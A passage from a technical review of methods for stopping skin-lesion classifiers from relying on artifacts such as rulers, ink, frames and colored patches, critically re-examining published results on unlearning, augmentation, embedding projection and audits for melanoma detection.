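It then keeps the 10 percent of channels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With α = 0.4, a channel with activations of 6 on the lesion and 1 on the ruler scores 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. A channel with 3 on the lesion and 5 on the ruler scores −1.8 and would probably be set to zero.

At the highest bias level, using 20 points on the lesion and 20 on artifacts raised the AUC from 0.584 to 0.750. One point of each kind gave 0.722, about the same as NoiseCrop's 0.727, which requires an outline of the whole lesion. When the artifact point was replaced by one anywhere in the background, the AUC was 0.682.

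The method also beat NoiseCrop at every weaker level of bias. But Bissoto and colleagues expect any robust network to score below an uncorrected one when the bias is low, for the reason they gave in 2022. They tested the method only on ISIC 2019, so it is unknown whether it would avoid NoiseCrop's losses on outside collections.

### Adding artifacts at random

Targeted data augmentation weakens the correlation by adding artifacts to the training images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues pasted a black frame or a ruler onto each image with probability *p*, whatever the diagnosis. If a share *a* of a class already has the artifact, the new share is

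*a*′ = *a* + *p*(1 − *a*)

Pasting a frame onto each training image with probability *p* = 0.5 raises the share of images with a frame from 26 to 63 percent for malignant lesions and from 5 to 53 percent for benign ones, based on a hand count of the original images. The ratio between the two shares falls from 5 to 1.2. This works only if the network treats pasted frames like real ones. At *p* = 1 the correlation vanishes, but every training image then has a frame.

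They trained three networks on ISIC images and tested them on about 7,500 others, first unaltered and then with an artifact added to every image. The test frames differed from the training frames. Each cell gives the percentage without augmentation, then with augmentation at *p* = 0.5.

| Network, artifact | Predictions changed by the artifact | F1, unaltered images | F1, artifact inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
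| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6 / 0.7 | 88.2 / 88.2 | 51.9 / 87.1 |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7 / 4.1 | 86.6 / 79.1 | 73.8 / 73.2 |
| Vision transformer, frame | 66.6 / 2.1 | 88.9 / 90.2 | 32.2 / 86.9 |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9 / 1.2 | 89.6 / 88.9 | 84.8 / 88.6 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3 / 2.1 | 87.9 / 89.0 | 76.7 / 81.6 |
| Vision transformer, ruler | 2.5 / 0.5 | 88.9 / 80.3 | 87.5 / 80.2 |

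Before augmentation, DenseNet121 and the vision transformer changed many predictions from benign to malignant when a frame appeared. After augmentation, both almost stopped doing so and performed no worse on unaltered images. These gains are among the largest from any correction for a common artifact.

The other results contradict the paper's claim of a negligible increase in errors. EfficientNet-B2 lost 7.5 points of F1 on unaltered images and gained nothing on framed ones. With *p* = 0.25, it lost 3.3 points on unaltered images and gained 4.8 on framed ones. The vision transformer trained with rulers changed its predictions less often when a ruler appeared, but its F1 fell by more than 7 points both with and without rulers. Counting only changed predictions would therefore have made a harmful correction look successful.

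All the test images came from ISIC, and the artifacts in the second test were pasted onto the images. Running the augmented networks on a trap set would show whether they also ignore real frames and rulers.

In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) use a program to choose which artifacts to add. It clusters the training images of each diagnosis and checks how much each artifact's direction would help the classifier in different clusters. If the benefit varies widely between clusters, the program treats the artifact as unreliable and blends pictures of it into images of the other diagnosis. Wu and colleagues report a 9.6 percent improvement over earlier methods on skin lesions.

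They used the published trap sets. Zaigrajew and colleagues later found two problems with these sets. The five sets share many images and have similar biases, so a gain on several of them is not much stronger evidence than a gain on one. The validation images are also in the training set, so choosing settings on them can favor a network that has memorized its shortcuts.

### Projection on a trap set in 2026

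Zaigrajew and colleagues used one of these trap sets to measure how projection affects accuracy on images without the artifact. They trained a small classifier on image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and projected out the directions for dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers one at a time. The table gives the average absolute change in accuracy on artifact-free images, plus or minus two standard errors.

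| Direction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.6 ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 2.3 ± 2.8 |
| Difference in means | 9.0 ± 6.7 |

These results fit the earlier experiments on ISIC 2019, where projecting out the difference in means did much more harm than projecting out a classifier's weights. But *SwordBench* sets the component along the direction to zero, and P-ClArC sets it to its average over artifact-free images. Zero may be far from the values the classifier normally receives, so P-ClArC might do less damage.

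The benchmark doesn't report whether projection improved the diagnosis of lesions with an artifact. Its accuracy figures also combine missed cancers with false alarms. Because 61 percent of the ruler-free test images are malignant, a loss of accuracy on them could be mostly missed cancers.

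## Unlearning artifacts and testing on images from other hospitals

Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained a network to ignore seven artifacts at once, so we can't tell from their results which corrections helped and which did harm. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested such corrections one at a time. They compared three ways of making a network unlearn ink or rulers, used the same methods to make it unlearn the camera, and tested the networks on images from outside the ISIC archive.

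### Three ways to unlearn an artifact

The design resembles the one Bissoto, Valle and Avila used, but most of the networks have one auxiliary head instead of seven artifact classifiers. A shared feature extractor passes its activations to a melanoma head and to the auxiliary head, which predicts, for example, whether the image contains ink. Each head is a single layer.

The three methods give the extractor different losses. Let *L*(mel) be the melanoma head's prediction error, *L*(art) the auxiliary head's error, and *q*(*b*) the probability that the auxiliary head gives to answer *b*, here "ink" or "no ink". In LNTL, the extractor minimizes

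*L*(mel) − μ *L*(art) + λ Σ *q*(*b*) log *q*(*b*)

The second term is the reversed error used in the trap-set experiment. The last term is lowest when the head gives every answer the same probability.

Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), which Alvi and colleagues published in 2019, uses a "confusion loss" instead of the reversed error. With *n* possible answers, the extractor minimizes

*L*(mel) − α × (1/*n*) Σ log *q*(*b*)

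This loss is also lowest when all answers are equally likely. Training alternates between improving the auxiliary head and improving the rest of the network. The third method, CLGR, adds the reversed error to the confusion loss.

The reversed error is a weak signal when the artifact is easy to detect. If the auxiliary head correctly gives ink a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its error with respect to its raw score for ink is only 0.01 in size. The gradient of the confusion loss is 0.49, before weighting. Reversal also continues past uncertain predictions toward confidently wrong ones, which would still reveal the ink. LNTL's last term counteracts this, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei gave it a weight of only 0.01.

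### Why the features can't lose the artifact completely

When an artifact accompanies one diagnosis, unlearning the artifact conflicts with learning the diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images with ink, all malignant, and 34,000 without ink, of which 1,000 are malignant. Even if a network recognized every cancer from the lesion alone, its features would help the auxiliary head predict ink, because half of the malignant lesions have ink and none of the benign ones do. To remove all the information that helps the head predict ink, the extractor would have to discard evidence of cancer as well.

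The weight of the unlearning term therefore sets a compromise, which gets worse as the correlation gets stronger. The same problem arises when clinics use different cameras and see different proportions of cancers.

### Ink and rulers on the Heidelberg lesions

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained on 35,574 images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges. They found skin-marker ink with a color filter and checked the results by hand. They labeled all the rulers by hand because the filter confused rulers with hair.

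They wanted to reproduce the errors that Winkler and colleagues had found in a marketed classifier, but its training data are proprietary, so they built the bias into their own training data. For the ink experiment, they deleted every benign image with ink and duplicated the malignant images with ink 20 times, randomly altering each copy. They prepared a separate training set for the ruler experiment in the same way, but with 18 duplications. They were assuming that ink appeared mostly beside cancers in the marketed classifier's training images, as Winkler and colleagues suspected. Their experiments can't show whether unlearning would help a network that responds to ink because ink resembles melanoma.

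The test images were the 107 nevi and 23 melanomas from Heidelberg, with and without ink. The images from the Heidelberg scale-bar study were not available, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei pasted rulers onto the unmarked images. They trained an EfficientNet-B3 six times with each method. The table gives the average AUC and the average accuracy (%) at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Correction | AUC, plain / ink | Accuracy, plain / ink | AUC, plain / ruler | Accuracy, plain / ruler |
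|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 / 0.902 | 90.3 / 85.3 | 0.999 / 0.831 | 96.1 / 68.2 |
| LNTL | 0.991 / 0.957 | 91.8 / 90.6 | 0.997 / 0.874 | 95.4 / 77.8 |
| TABE | 0.998 / 0.917 | 92.8 / 83.6 | 0.992 / 0.938 | 95.5 / 83.5 |
| CLGR | 0.998 / 0.949 | 92.7 / 91.5 | 0.999 / 0.958 | 96.3 / 89.9 |

LNTL recovered 63 percent of the AUC lost to ink but only 26 percent of that lost to rulers. TABE recovered 64 percent of the loss from rulers, but its gain on ink was no larger than the variation between training runs. CLGR was the only method that recovered more than half of both losses. The weak gradient of the reversed error may explain why LNTL did poorly on rulers, but not why it did best on ink.

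None of the methods noticeably harmed performance on the plain images. However, these lesions are easy to classify. The uncorrected network already scores 0.99 on them, so this test would reveal only a large loss.

### Errors at a fixed cutoff

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei do not report sensitivity. They use the AUC instead and leave the choice of cutoff to medical professionals. Sensitivity can only be estimated within a wide range from the accuracies they report. With rulers in the images, the uncorrected network misclassified about 41 of the 130 lesions. At least 18 of these errors were false alarms, because the set has only 23 melanomas. CLGR reduced the errors to about 13, but all 13 could have been missed melanomas, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 43 to 100 percent.

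The cutoff of 0.5 was also a poor choice for these networks. In the ink experiment, the uncorrected network was tested on plain images with 2,461 possible pairs of one melanoma and one nevus, and it scored the nevus higher in only about 25 of them. With so few misranked pairs, the best cutoff would produce at most about six errors, but 0.5 produced about 13. A hospital would have to set its own cutoff, with or without unlearning.

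### Unlearning the camera

For the camera experiments, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the training images without the artificial bias. The auxiliary head had to identify the imaging instrument. They had no instrument labels and used the original image dimensions instead, which ISIC had told them were a good substitute. They kept the images in the eight most common sizes, 98 percent of the total, and discarded the rest.

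They resized every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, so the network had to recognize the instrument from something other than image size, perhaps color, sharpness or framing. ISIC also told them that image dimensions are linked to the clinic of origin, so unlearning the instrument probably meant unlearning the clinic too.

They tested the networks on five sets of images:

- The teaching atlas, published in Milan, supplies two test sets, one dermoscopic and one of ordinary photographs, each showing the same 1,011 lesions.
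- The Asan set has 852 ordinary photographs from the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, mostly of Korean patients.
- MClass, a benchmark that German researchers had given to dermatologists, has 100 dermoscopic images and 100 ordinary photographs of other lesions. Each set has 20 malignant lesions. The dermoscopic images come from the ISIC archive, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei removed them from the training data.

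The next table gives AUCs for ResNeXt-101, the network studied in most detail. It also includes networks that unlearned ink or rulers instead of the instrument, again without artificial bias in the training data. Cells with three values list LNTL, TABE and CLGR in that order.

| Test images | No unlearning | Instrument | Ink | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.776 / 0.817 / 0.784 | 0.737 / 0.788 / 0.758 | 0.818 / 0.813 / 0.818 |
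| Atlas, photographs | 0.616 | 0.597 / 0.674 / 0.650 | 0.589 / 0.658 / 0.583 | 0.616 / 0.667 / 0.610 |
| Asan, photographs | 0.768 | 0.746 / 0.857 / 0.785 | 0.631 / 0.768 / 0.679 | 0.705 / 0.679 / 0.760 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.821 / 0.908 / 0.818 | 0.731 / 0.889 / 0.819 | 0.849 / 0.865 / 0.886 |
| MClass, photographs | 0.744 | 0.778 / 0.768 / 0.807 | 0.799 / 0.851 / 0.774 | 0.759 / 0.846 / 0.882 |

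Unlearning the instrument with TABE clearly improved performance on the Asan photographs, the atlas photographs and the MClass dermoscopic images. LNTL lowered the AUC on four of the five test sets.

Small differences in this table mean little. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei give no standard deviations for these tests, but they list instrument unlearning with LNTL on ResNeXt-101 twice, and the AUCs differ by up to 0.028. If the settings were the same, a difference of 0.03 can arise by chance in training. The MClass sets are also very small. With 20 malignant and 80 benign images, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06.

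### The same correction in five networks

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose ResNeXt-101 for closer study because it had the highest AUC on three of the five test sets. Choosing it this way makes its results somewhat optimistic. They also unlearned the instrument in EfficientNet-B3, ResNet-101, DenseNet and Inception-v3. Averaging over all five networks gives these changes in AUC.

| Test images | No unlearning | LNTL | TABE | CLGR |
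|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.783 | −0.022 | +0.004 | −0.019 |
| Atlas, photographs | 0.575 | −0.014 | +0.037 | +0.017 |
| Asan, photographs | 0.655 | +0.057 | +0.072 | +0.107 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.830 | −0.003 | +0.025 | +0.022 |
| MClass, photographs | 0.728 | −0.042 | +0.072 | +0.046 |

The effect of TABE depended on the network. It raised EfficientNet-B3's AUC on all five test sets, by 0.054 to 0.208, and lowered ResNet-101's on all five, by 0.011 to 0.087. The largest gain, 0.208, came on the Asan photographs, where the uncorrected EfficientNet-B3 had scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

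### Did unlearning ink or rulers help elsewhere?

The ink and ruler corrections helped ResNeXt-101 much less on images from other hospitals. None of the six corrections raised the AUC on the dermoscopic atlas or the Asan photographs, and some lowered it considerably. Unlearning ink with LNTL reduced it by 0.082 on the atlas and by 0.137 on Asan.

All six did raise it on the 100 MClass photographs, by up to 0.138, and so did all three instrument corrections. The uncorrected network may have done unusually badly on those 100 photographs, which would make every correction look good.

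A summary table in the main text of *Skin Deep Unlearning* makes the ruler correction look more effective than it was because it compares ResNeXt-101 results with the EfficientNet-B3 baseline. In that table, unlearning rulers with CLGR appears to raise the Asan AUC from 0.477 to 0.760, but the correct baseline, given in the appendix, is 0.768.

Combining two auxiliary heads rarely helped. Of 14 combinations of an instrument head with an ink or ruler head, only two beat the uncorrected network on the dermoscopic atlas. The best combination scored 0.828 and the worst 0.573. This supports Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's suspicion that some of the seven heads in Bissoto, Valle and Avila's experiment interfered with one another.

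### What a hospital could expect

For a hospital that uses a dermatoscope, the most relevant test set is the dermoscopic atlas, because it is the only dermoscopic one from outside the archive. Three methods of instrument unlearning were each tested in five networks, and the AUC on the atlas rose in only four of the 15 tests. Neither kind of unlearning has therefore been shown to improve the classifier on dermoscopic images from another clinic.

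The evidence is better for the Asan set, which contains ordinary photographs from another hospital. Instrument unlearning raised the AUC on this set in 13 of the 15 tests. But the networks had trained only on dermoscopic images, so these gains may reflect the change in image type more than the change of hospital.

The resulting classifiers would still flag many benign lesions as malignant. If the scores of malignant and benign lesions follow bell curves of equal width, a ResNeXt-101 set to detect 90 percent of the cancers would flag about 60 percent of the benign Asan lesions without unlearning and 41 percent after unlearning the instrument with TABE. It would flag 81 percent of the benign lesions in the atlas photographs without unlearning and 74 percent with it.

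Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also write that unlearning the instrument with CLGR raised ResNeXt-101 above experienced dermatologists on the MClass photographs, with 0.807 against 0.769. But the network's score is an AUC, while the dermatologists' score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which the benchmark uses because a dermatologist gives one answer per lesion and has no cutoff to vary. If the network's scores for malignant and benign lesions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.807 corresponds to an average of at most 0.73, below the dermatologists' 0.769. On the dermoscopic images, where the dermatologists scored 0.671, even the uncorrected network would be ahead by this measure, at about 0.77.

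### External tests from 2025 and 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an artifact-corrected classifier on images from a clinic that supplied no training data and report its melanoma sensitivity at a fixed cutoff. The closest test, by Attia and Mukherjee, used 100 ISIC images of darker skin, and repainting the background raised accuracy only from 64 to 66 percent.

They also sorted those 100 images by how closely the network's activations resembled those for the training images. On the 63 familiar images, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.676 with the correction, and accuracy fell from 81.0 to 79.4 percent. On the other 37, the uncorrected network diagnosed about 13 correctly and the corrected one about 16. The small overall gain came from these unfamiliar images, where both networks scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing on a balanced set. The correction may have made the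 ranking worse on the familiar images, though 63 images are too few to be sure.

Attia and Mukherjee also trained a network with a reversed auxiliary head that predicted the brightness of the image border. On test images with replaced backgrounds, this network was 73.4 percent accurate, compared with an average of 74.5 percent for uncorrected networks and 81.0 percent for the one trained on repainted backgrounds. Border brightness is only one property of a background, so a network can unlearn it and still use the others. Attia and Mukherjee report no result for this network on the darker-skin images.

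*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid using artifact labels. Its network has one branch for evidence about the lesion and another for everything else, and training penalizes any information that the two share. Balanced accuracy on ISIC 2019 was 75.0 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 69.0 percent for the same network without the penalty. Gains were similar on HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20.

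The network was trained and tested on images from the same collection each time, so artifacts could still help it on the test images. The penalty also doesn't control which branch encodes the rulers. If rulers help predict the diagnosis, the lesion branch can use them as long as the other branch doesn't encode them too. Testing the network trained on HAM10000 on images from another clinic would be more informative.

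Other researchers have tested corrected classifiers on outside collections, but they corrected for something other than artifacts:

- In *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) unlearned skin tone and concluded that this "may improve generalisation".
- *SWiFT* (2025) corrects for skin tone and gender, with tests on four outside melanoma sets.
- *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) covers corrections for sex and age, tested on PAD-UFES-20 and the atlas without further training. It includes no significance tests.
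- *MIFR* (2026) describes a network trained on paired images to represent a lesion in the same way in dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. The AUC on PAD-UFES-20 was more than 7.8 percent higher than that of the base model.
- Sultana, Yap and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiDA-M*, used medical concepts such as ulceration to carry a classifier over from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs. They report better melanoma sensitivity than earlier methods on six unseen collections.

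The last two address the same change of image type as the Asan test, and their gains fit the pattern in *Skin Deep Unlearning*. These gains don't show whether the networks stopped using rulers or ink.

A clinic that can supply its own unlabeled images can also use domain adaptation, which trains the network on those images as well as on the labeled archive. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and Fogelberg, 2023) compared eight such methods on dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi. All eight improved the balance between precision and sensitivity on most of the image collections tested. Unlearning needs no images from the new clinic, but it can't adjust to differences there.

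AUC alone can miss a large drop in accuracy on images from another clinical collection. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, trained six networks on HAM10000 after removing hair from the images and evening out the colors, and tested them on 15,172 images from Barcelona. The AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, but balanced accuracy, originally 66 to 70 percent, fell by 25 points. The networks still ranked lesions fairly well but often chose the wrong diagnosis. Because the team trained no network without hair removal, the test can't show whether removing hair helped.

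Pınar and colleagues also used 961 other Barcelona images to readjust the six networks' confidence, which helped only two. Their method, temperature scaling, makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change which diagnosis is most probable, so it could not have restored the lost accuracy. A hospital would need its own labeled images to do that by setting a separate cutoff for melanoma.

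## Correcting frozen embeddings of dermatology foundation models

A hospital can classify skin lesions with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on many images. The model turns each image into a long vector called an embedding, and the hospital trains only a small classifier on these vectors, usually a linear one known as a probe. The *SwordBench* test used this setup, with DINOv2 as the foundation model. Because the foundation model stays frozen, a correction can change only the finished embedding, the images that train the probe, or the probe itself.

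Some of these models, such as CLIP, were trained on images paired with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. It can therefore classify a lesion without a probe, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of two phrases, one for a benign lesion and one for a malignant lesion, and picks the closer phrase.

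A network trained on ISIC learns to detect patches because they help predict the diagnosis. A foundation model may represent patches only because it has learned to represent colored objects in general, and the probe can then learn to associate them with benign lesions when researchers train it on ISIC images.

### Subtracting a direction described in words

To estimate an artifact direction, Anders and colleagues needed example images with and without the artifact. With a model like CLIP, a written description can replace the examples. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, write one phrase for each state of the artifact, such as "patch" and "no patch", and scale its text embedding to length 1. For an image with state *a*, their method, TIE, replaces the image embedding *h* with

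*h* − λₐ*v*ₐ

where *v*ₐ is the text vector for that state and λₐ is the average of *v*ₐᵀ*h* over all images in that state. A variant called TIE* doesn't need artifact labels. It assigns each image the state whose phrase is closest to its embedding.

Projection removes each image's own component along the direction, while TIE subtracts the same amount from every image in a state. If two patched images have components of 0.5 and 0.3 and the average is 0.4, TIE leaves them at 0.1 and −0.1, while full projection leaves both at 0. TIE therefore preserves the difference between the two images, which might contain evidence about the lesions.

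Lu and colleagues tested TIE on ISIC images with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. They grouped the images by diagnosis and artifact and reported worst-group and average accuracy.

| Correction | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 70.2 |
| Artifact named in the diagnosis phrases | 12.1 | 30.1 |
| Projection of the text embeddings (Orth-Cali) | 21.4 | 72.5 |
| Projection of the image embeddings (ROBOSHOT) | 53.3 | 59.8 |
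| TIE | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| TIE* | 61.1 | 71.7 |

TIE raised the worst group's score by 24 points and barely lowered the average. ROBOSHOT raised the worst group's score by 11 points and lowered the average by 10, which is consistent with the damage that projection did in networks trained on ISIC. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because ROBOSHOT gets its descriptions from a language model and also amplifies features that the language model labels as helpful.

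The worst group may be small. To two decimals, the scores of TIE, TIE* and Orth-Cali equal 83/126, 77/126 and 27/126, so all three probably come from the same group of 126 images, or a multiple of that. If the group has 126 images, knowing the true artifact labels helped TIE classify only six more images correctly than TIE*.

### A separate cutoff for patched images

With two diagnoses, TIE does nothing more than change the cutoff. Let *m* and *b* be the text embeddings for malignant and benign. The classifier calls a lesion malignant when *h*ᵀ(*m* − *b*) is above zero. After TIE, this score becomes

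*h*ᵀ(*m* − *b*) − λₐ*v*ₐᵀ(*m* − *b*)

The second term is the same for every image in a state, so TIE gives patched images one cutoff and unpatched images another without changing the order of the scores within each group. In a clinic that uses no patches, TIE would separate cancers from moles exactly as well as before. A hospital with some labeled images could choose the two cutoffs directly.

This also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from correcting a shortcut. BiomedCLIP had no probe trained on ISIC diagnoses, so its errors may not come from the link between patches and benign lesions in ISIC. The wording of the two diagnosis phrases sets the original cutoff, and a poor cutoff alone could leave one group with 42 percent accuracy.

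The results also don't show whether TIE found more cancers. The worst group's accuracy only sets a minimum for sensitivity, which was at least 65.9 percent with TIE and at least 42.2 percent without it. The uncorrected classifier could still have had the higher sensitivity if its worst group was benign, as happened in the re-test by Heo and colleagues.

TIE also requires someone to know about the artifact and describe it. The quality of the direction then depends on how well the text vector matches the artifact's effect on image embeddings. Lu and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch caused TIE's weak results with one version of CLIP on photographs of birds.

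A newer method uses example images as well as text. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that projection distorts the embeddings and that TIE assumes known artifact labels at test time. Their method compares each image with a small reference set for every combination of diagnosis and artifact. If the image lies far from a combination's set, the method lowers the image's similarity to the phrase for that combination. On chest X-rays with BiomedCLIP, worst-group accuracy was 65.2 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for TIE. These scores equal 15/23 and 12/23, so the advantage may come from only three images. They did not test the method on ISIC, where it would have trouble with patches because hardly any malignant images contain one.

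### Finding patches through generated descriptions

Removing patched images from the probe's training data does not change the embeddings, but it requires finding those images first. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) finds them using image descriptions from a vision-language model.

They first train the model to write more specific descriptions. It writes 16 for each picture, and a frozen CLIP model scores each one by how well it fits its own picture compared with the others in the batch:

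score = log [ exp(*t*ᵀ*v*/τ) / Σ exp(*t*ᵀ*v*′/τ) ]

Here *t* is the embedding of the description, *v* is the embedding of the picture it describes, and *v*′ ranges over the embeddings of all pictures in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences count. A phrase about the markings on a bird's wings scores higher than "small bird" because it fits fewer pictures. Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the high-scoring ones. This part used up to 1,300 unlabeled nature photographs and no skin images.

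Xiang and colleagues then applied the model to 29,967 ISIC images. It produced phrases such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker" without any artifact labels. The probe is a logistic regression, and its inputs for each image are the image's CLIP similarities to all the phrases.

The filtering did use labels. They clustered similar phrases and kept the ten clusters that best identified images from SONIC, an ISIC collection of benign lesions photographed with colored patches. They then removed the 6,463 training images that matched these clusters most strongly and retrained the probe. The filter had a precision of 95.5 percent and found 83.4 percent of the SONIC images.

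These figures imply that the training set contained about 7,401 SONIC images (6,463 × 0.955 / 0.834). That is 80.0 percent of the 9,251 images in ISIC's "Moles in children" collection, and 80 percent is a common share for training. The match strongly supports the earlier inference that most of the patches come from this collection.

It also means that the filter's precision and recall measure how well it identified images from the SONIC collection, and some of the images it missed may have no visible patch. Anyone who has the SONIC labels can drop the whole collection without generating any phrases, so the method would be more useful for an artifact that nobody has labeled. A person could probably pick out "green circular patch" from a list of phrases, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test the filter that way.

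### What the remaining errors mean for a patient

Xiang and colleagues inserted a patch into malignant test images that the probe had classified correctly. The patch changed 74.9 percent of these diagnoses to benign before filtering and 59.9 percent after filtering. A patient whose cancer the retrained probe would otherwise recognize therefore has about a 60 percent chance of a benign result if a similar patch is in the picture. A patient who relied on that result could miss a needed biopsy.

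The percentages exclude cancers that each probe missed even without a patch. If both probes caught 80 of 100 cancers in unaltered images, and adding a patch never changed a benign result to a malignant one, then with a patch beside every cancer the original probe would catch 20 of the 100 and the retrained probe would catch 32. Both numbers would be unacceptable in a clinic that uses patches.

Most patients have no patch beside the lesion, so performance on unaltered images matters more for them. Xiang and colleagues report no accuracy, sensitivity or specificity for unaltered ISIC images after filtering. If filtering cut sensitivity on those images by more than 37 percent, the retrained probe would catch fewer cancers than the original even in patched images (0.251 / 0.401 = 0.63). Such a large loss seems unlikely, because dropping the patched images did not lower the AUC on patch-free images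 in Rieger and colleagues' experiment. But about 290 of the images the filter removed were not from SONIC, and losing them would matter more if many showed cancers.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from the SONIC images, about 1,230 of them, that the filter missed and left in the training set. All of them were benign, so a patch still predicted a benign lesion. Repeating the test without the whole SONIC collection would show how much these images contributed.

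The frozen embedding may account for more of the errors. CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, so a patch that shifts this vector changes its similarity to every phrase, including phrases about the lesion. Even if the probe gave no weight to "green circular patch", its diagnosis could change because the patch lowered the similarity to a phrase about irregular borders. Filtering removes most of the examples from which the probe learned to associate patches with benign lesions, but it adds no images of cancers with patches. Inserting patches into training images of both diagnoses could train the probe to rely on phrases that a patch affects less.

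### Labels for sparse features

Another approach is to split the embedding into features and remove those that represent artifacts. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, carried out the labeling step for WhyLesion-CLIP, a vision-language model for skin lesions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the model's activations for ISIC 2019. It has 30,000 features but can use only 64 to reconstruct the vector for any one image, which encourages each feature to represent something specific.

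To label a feature, they collect 16 images that activate it strongly and 16 similar images that activate it weakly. GPT 5.2 looks at both sets and proposes labels for what only the first set has in common. To choose among the candidates, the program takes the embedding *p* of each strongly activating image and subtracts part of what it shares with its weakly activating counterpart *n*:

*p* − γ(*p*ᵀ*n*)*n*

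It averages the results, giving more weight to images that activate the feature more strongly, and picks the label whose text embedding is closest.

At γ = 1, this is a full projection, and it removed too much. The two sets of skin images had an average cosine of 0.96, and at that value a full projection leaves only 28 percent of the vector's length. Labels fitted the features better at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 1. The average correlation between a feature's activation and another dermatology model's score for how well the label matched each image was 0.25 at γ = 0.5 and 0.22 at γ = 1. Both correlations are low, so a label such as "ruler" would be weak grounds for deleting a feature without looking at its images.

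Bouanani and colleagues evaluated 64 features and describe two of them. One responds to hair, an artifact. Their method labeled the other "longitudinal nail streaks", while several other methods labeled it as a type of close-up photograph. A dark streak in a nail can be a sign of melanoma, but someone who believed the close-up label might remove the feature as a camera artifact.

They didn't remove either feature or correct a classifier, and neither feature represents a patch, ruler or ink. If a feature has activation *z* in an image and contributes along the direction *d*, subtracting *z* *d* from the embedding would remove its contribution. Images in which the feature is inactive would stay the same, which would avoid much of the damage that projection does to clean images. But the autoencoder may split one artifact among several features, and it may fail to reconstruct some of the artifact's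 effect on the embedding.

### One embedding for many tasks

A hospital may use the same embeddings for several purposes. A melanoma classifier should ignore rulers, but a program that measures lesions has to find them. Deleting the ruler direction from the stored embeddings could improve the classifier but break the measurement program.

With a linear probe, the hospital can avoid this conflict. Let *w* be the probe's weights. Applying P-ClArC's projection to an embedding *h* before the probe gives the score

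*w*ᵀ[*h* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*h* − *z*)] = (*w* − *v* *v*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*h* + constant

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe with edited weights, so the hospital can correct only the melanoma probe and leave the stored embeddings unchanged. The probe loses the same evidence as it would if the hospital projected the embeddings. Retraining it on the same patched images could bring the shortcut back through other directions that also indicate a patch.

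The broad pretraining also makes external tests harder to interpret. BiomedCLIP was trained on fifteen million pairs of scientific images and text, which may include published images from ISIC or from the external test sets themselves. A clinic's unpublished images would be a safer test.

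## Independent tests of whether a classifier still uses an artifact

The groups that proposed these corrections mostly chose their own tests, so a flaw in a test could make a failed correction look successful. Three studies from 2026 address this problem. Rane and colleagues checked whether common audits report artifacts that a network never learned to use. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, by Rahman, Islam and colleagues, checked whether audits can identify the feature that a classifier learned to detect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, compared five corrections under the same conditions.

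Some of these researchers have ties to the work being tested. Rane's co-authors include Frederik Pahde, Maximilian Dreyer and Wojciech Samek, who also wrote *Reveal to Revise*, though the results count against audits from their own group. Sidney Bender helped develop the correction that ranked highest in the comparison.

### How the usual tests can mislead

In *Reveal to Revise*, artifact relevance (the share of a heatmap that falls on the artifact) sometimes dropped without any gain in correct diagnoses. Heatmaps can also misrepresent the network. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which some kinds of heatmap stayed the same after researchers randomized the network's weights. They also cite a test in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a planted artifact.

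Directional sensitivity measures how a diagnosis score changes when the activations move slightly along the artifact direction. The best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports the share of images whose score rises:

TCAV = share of images with ∇*f*(*a*) · *v* > 0

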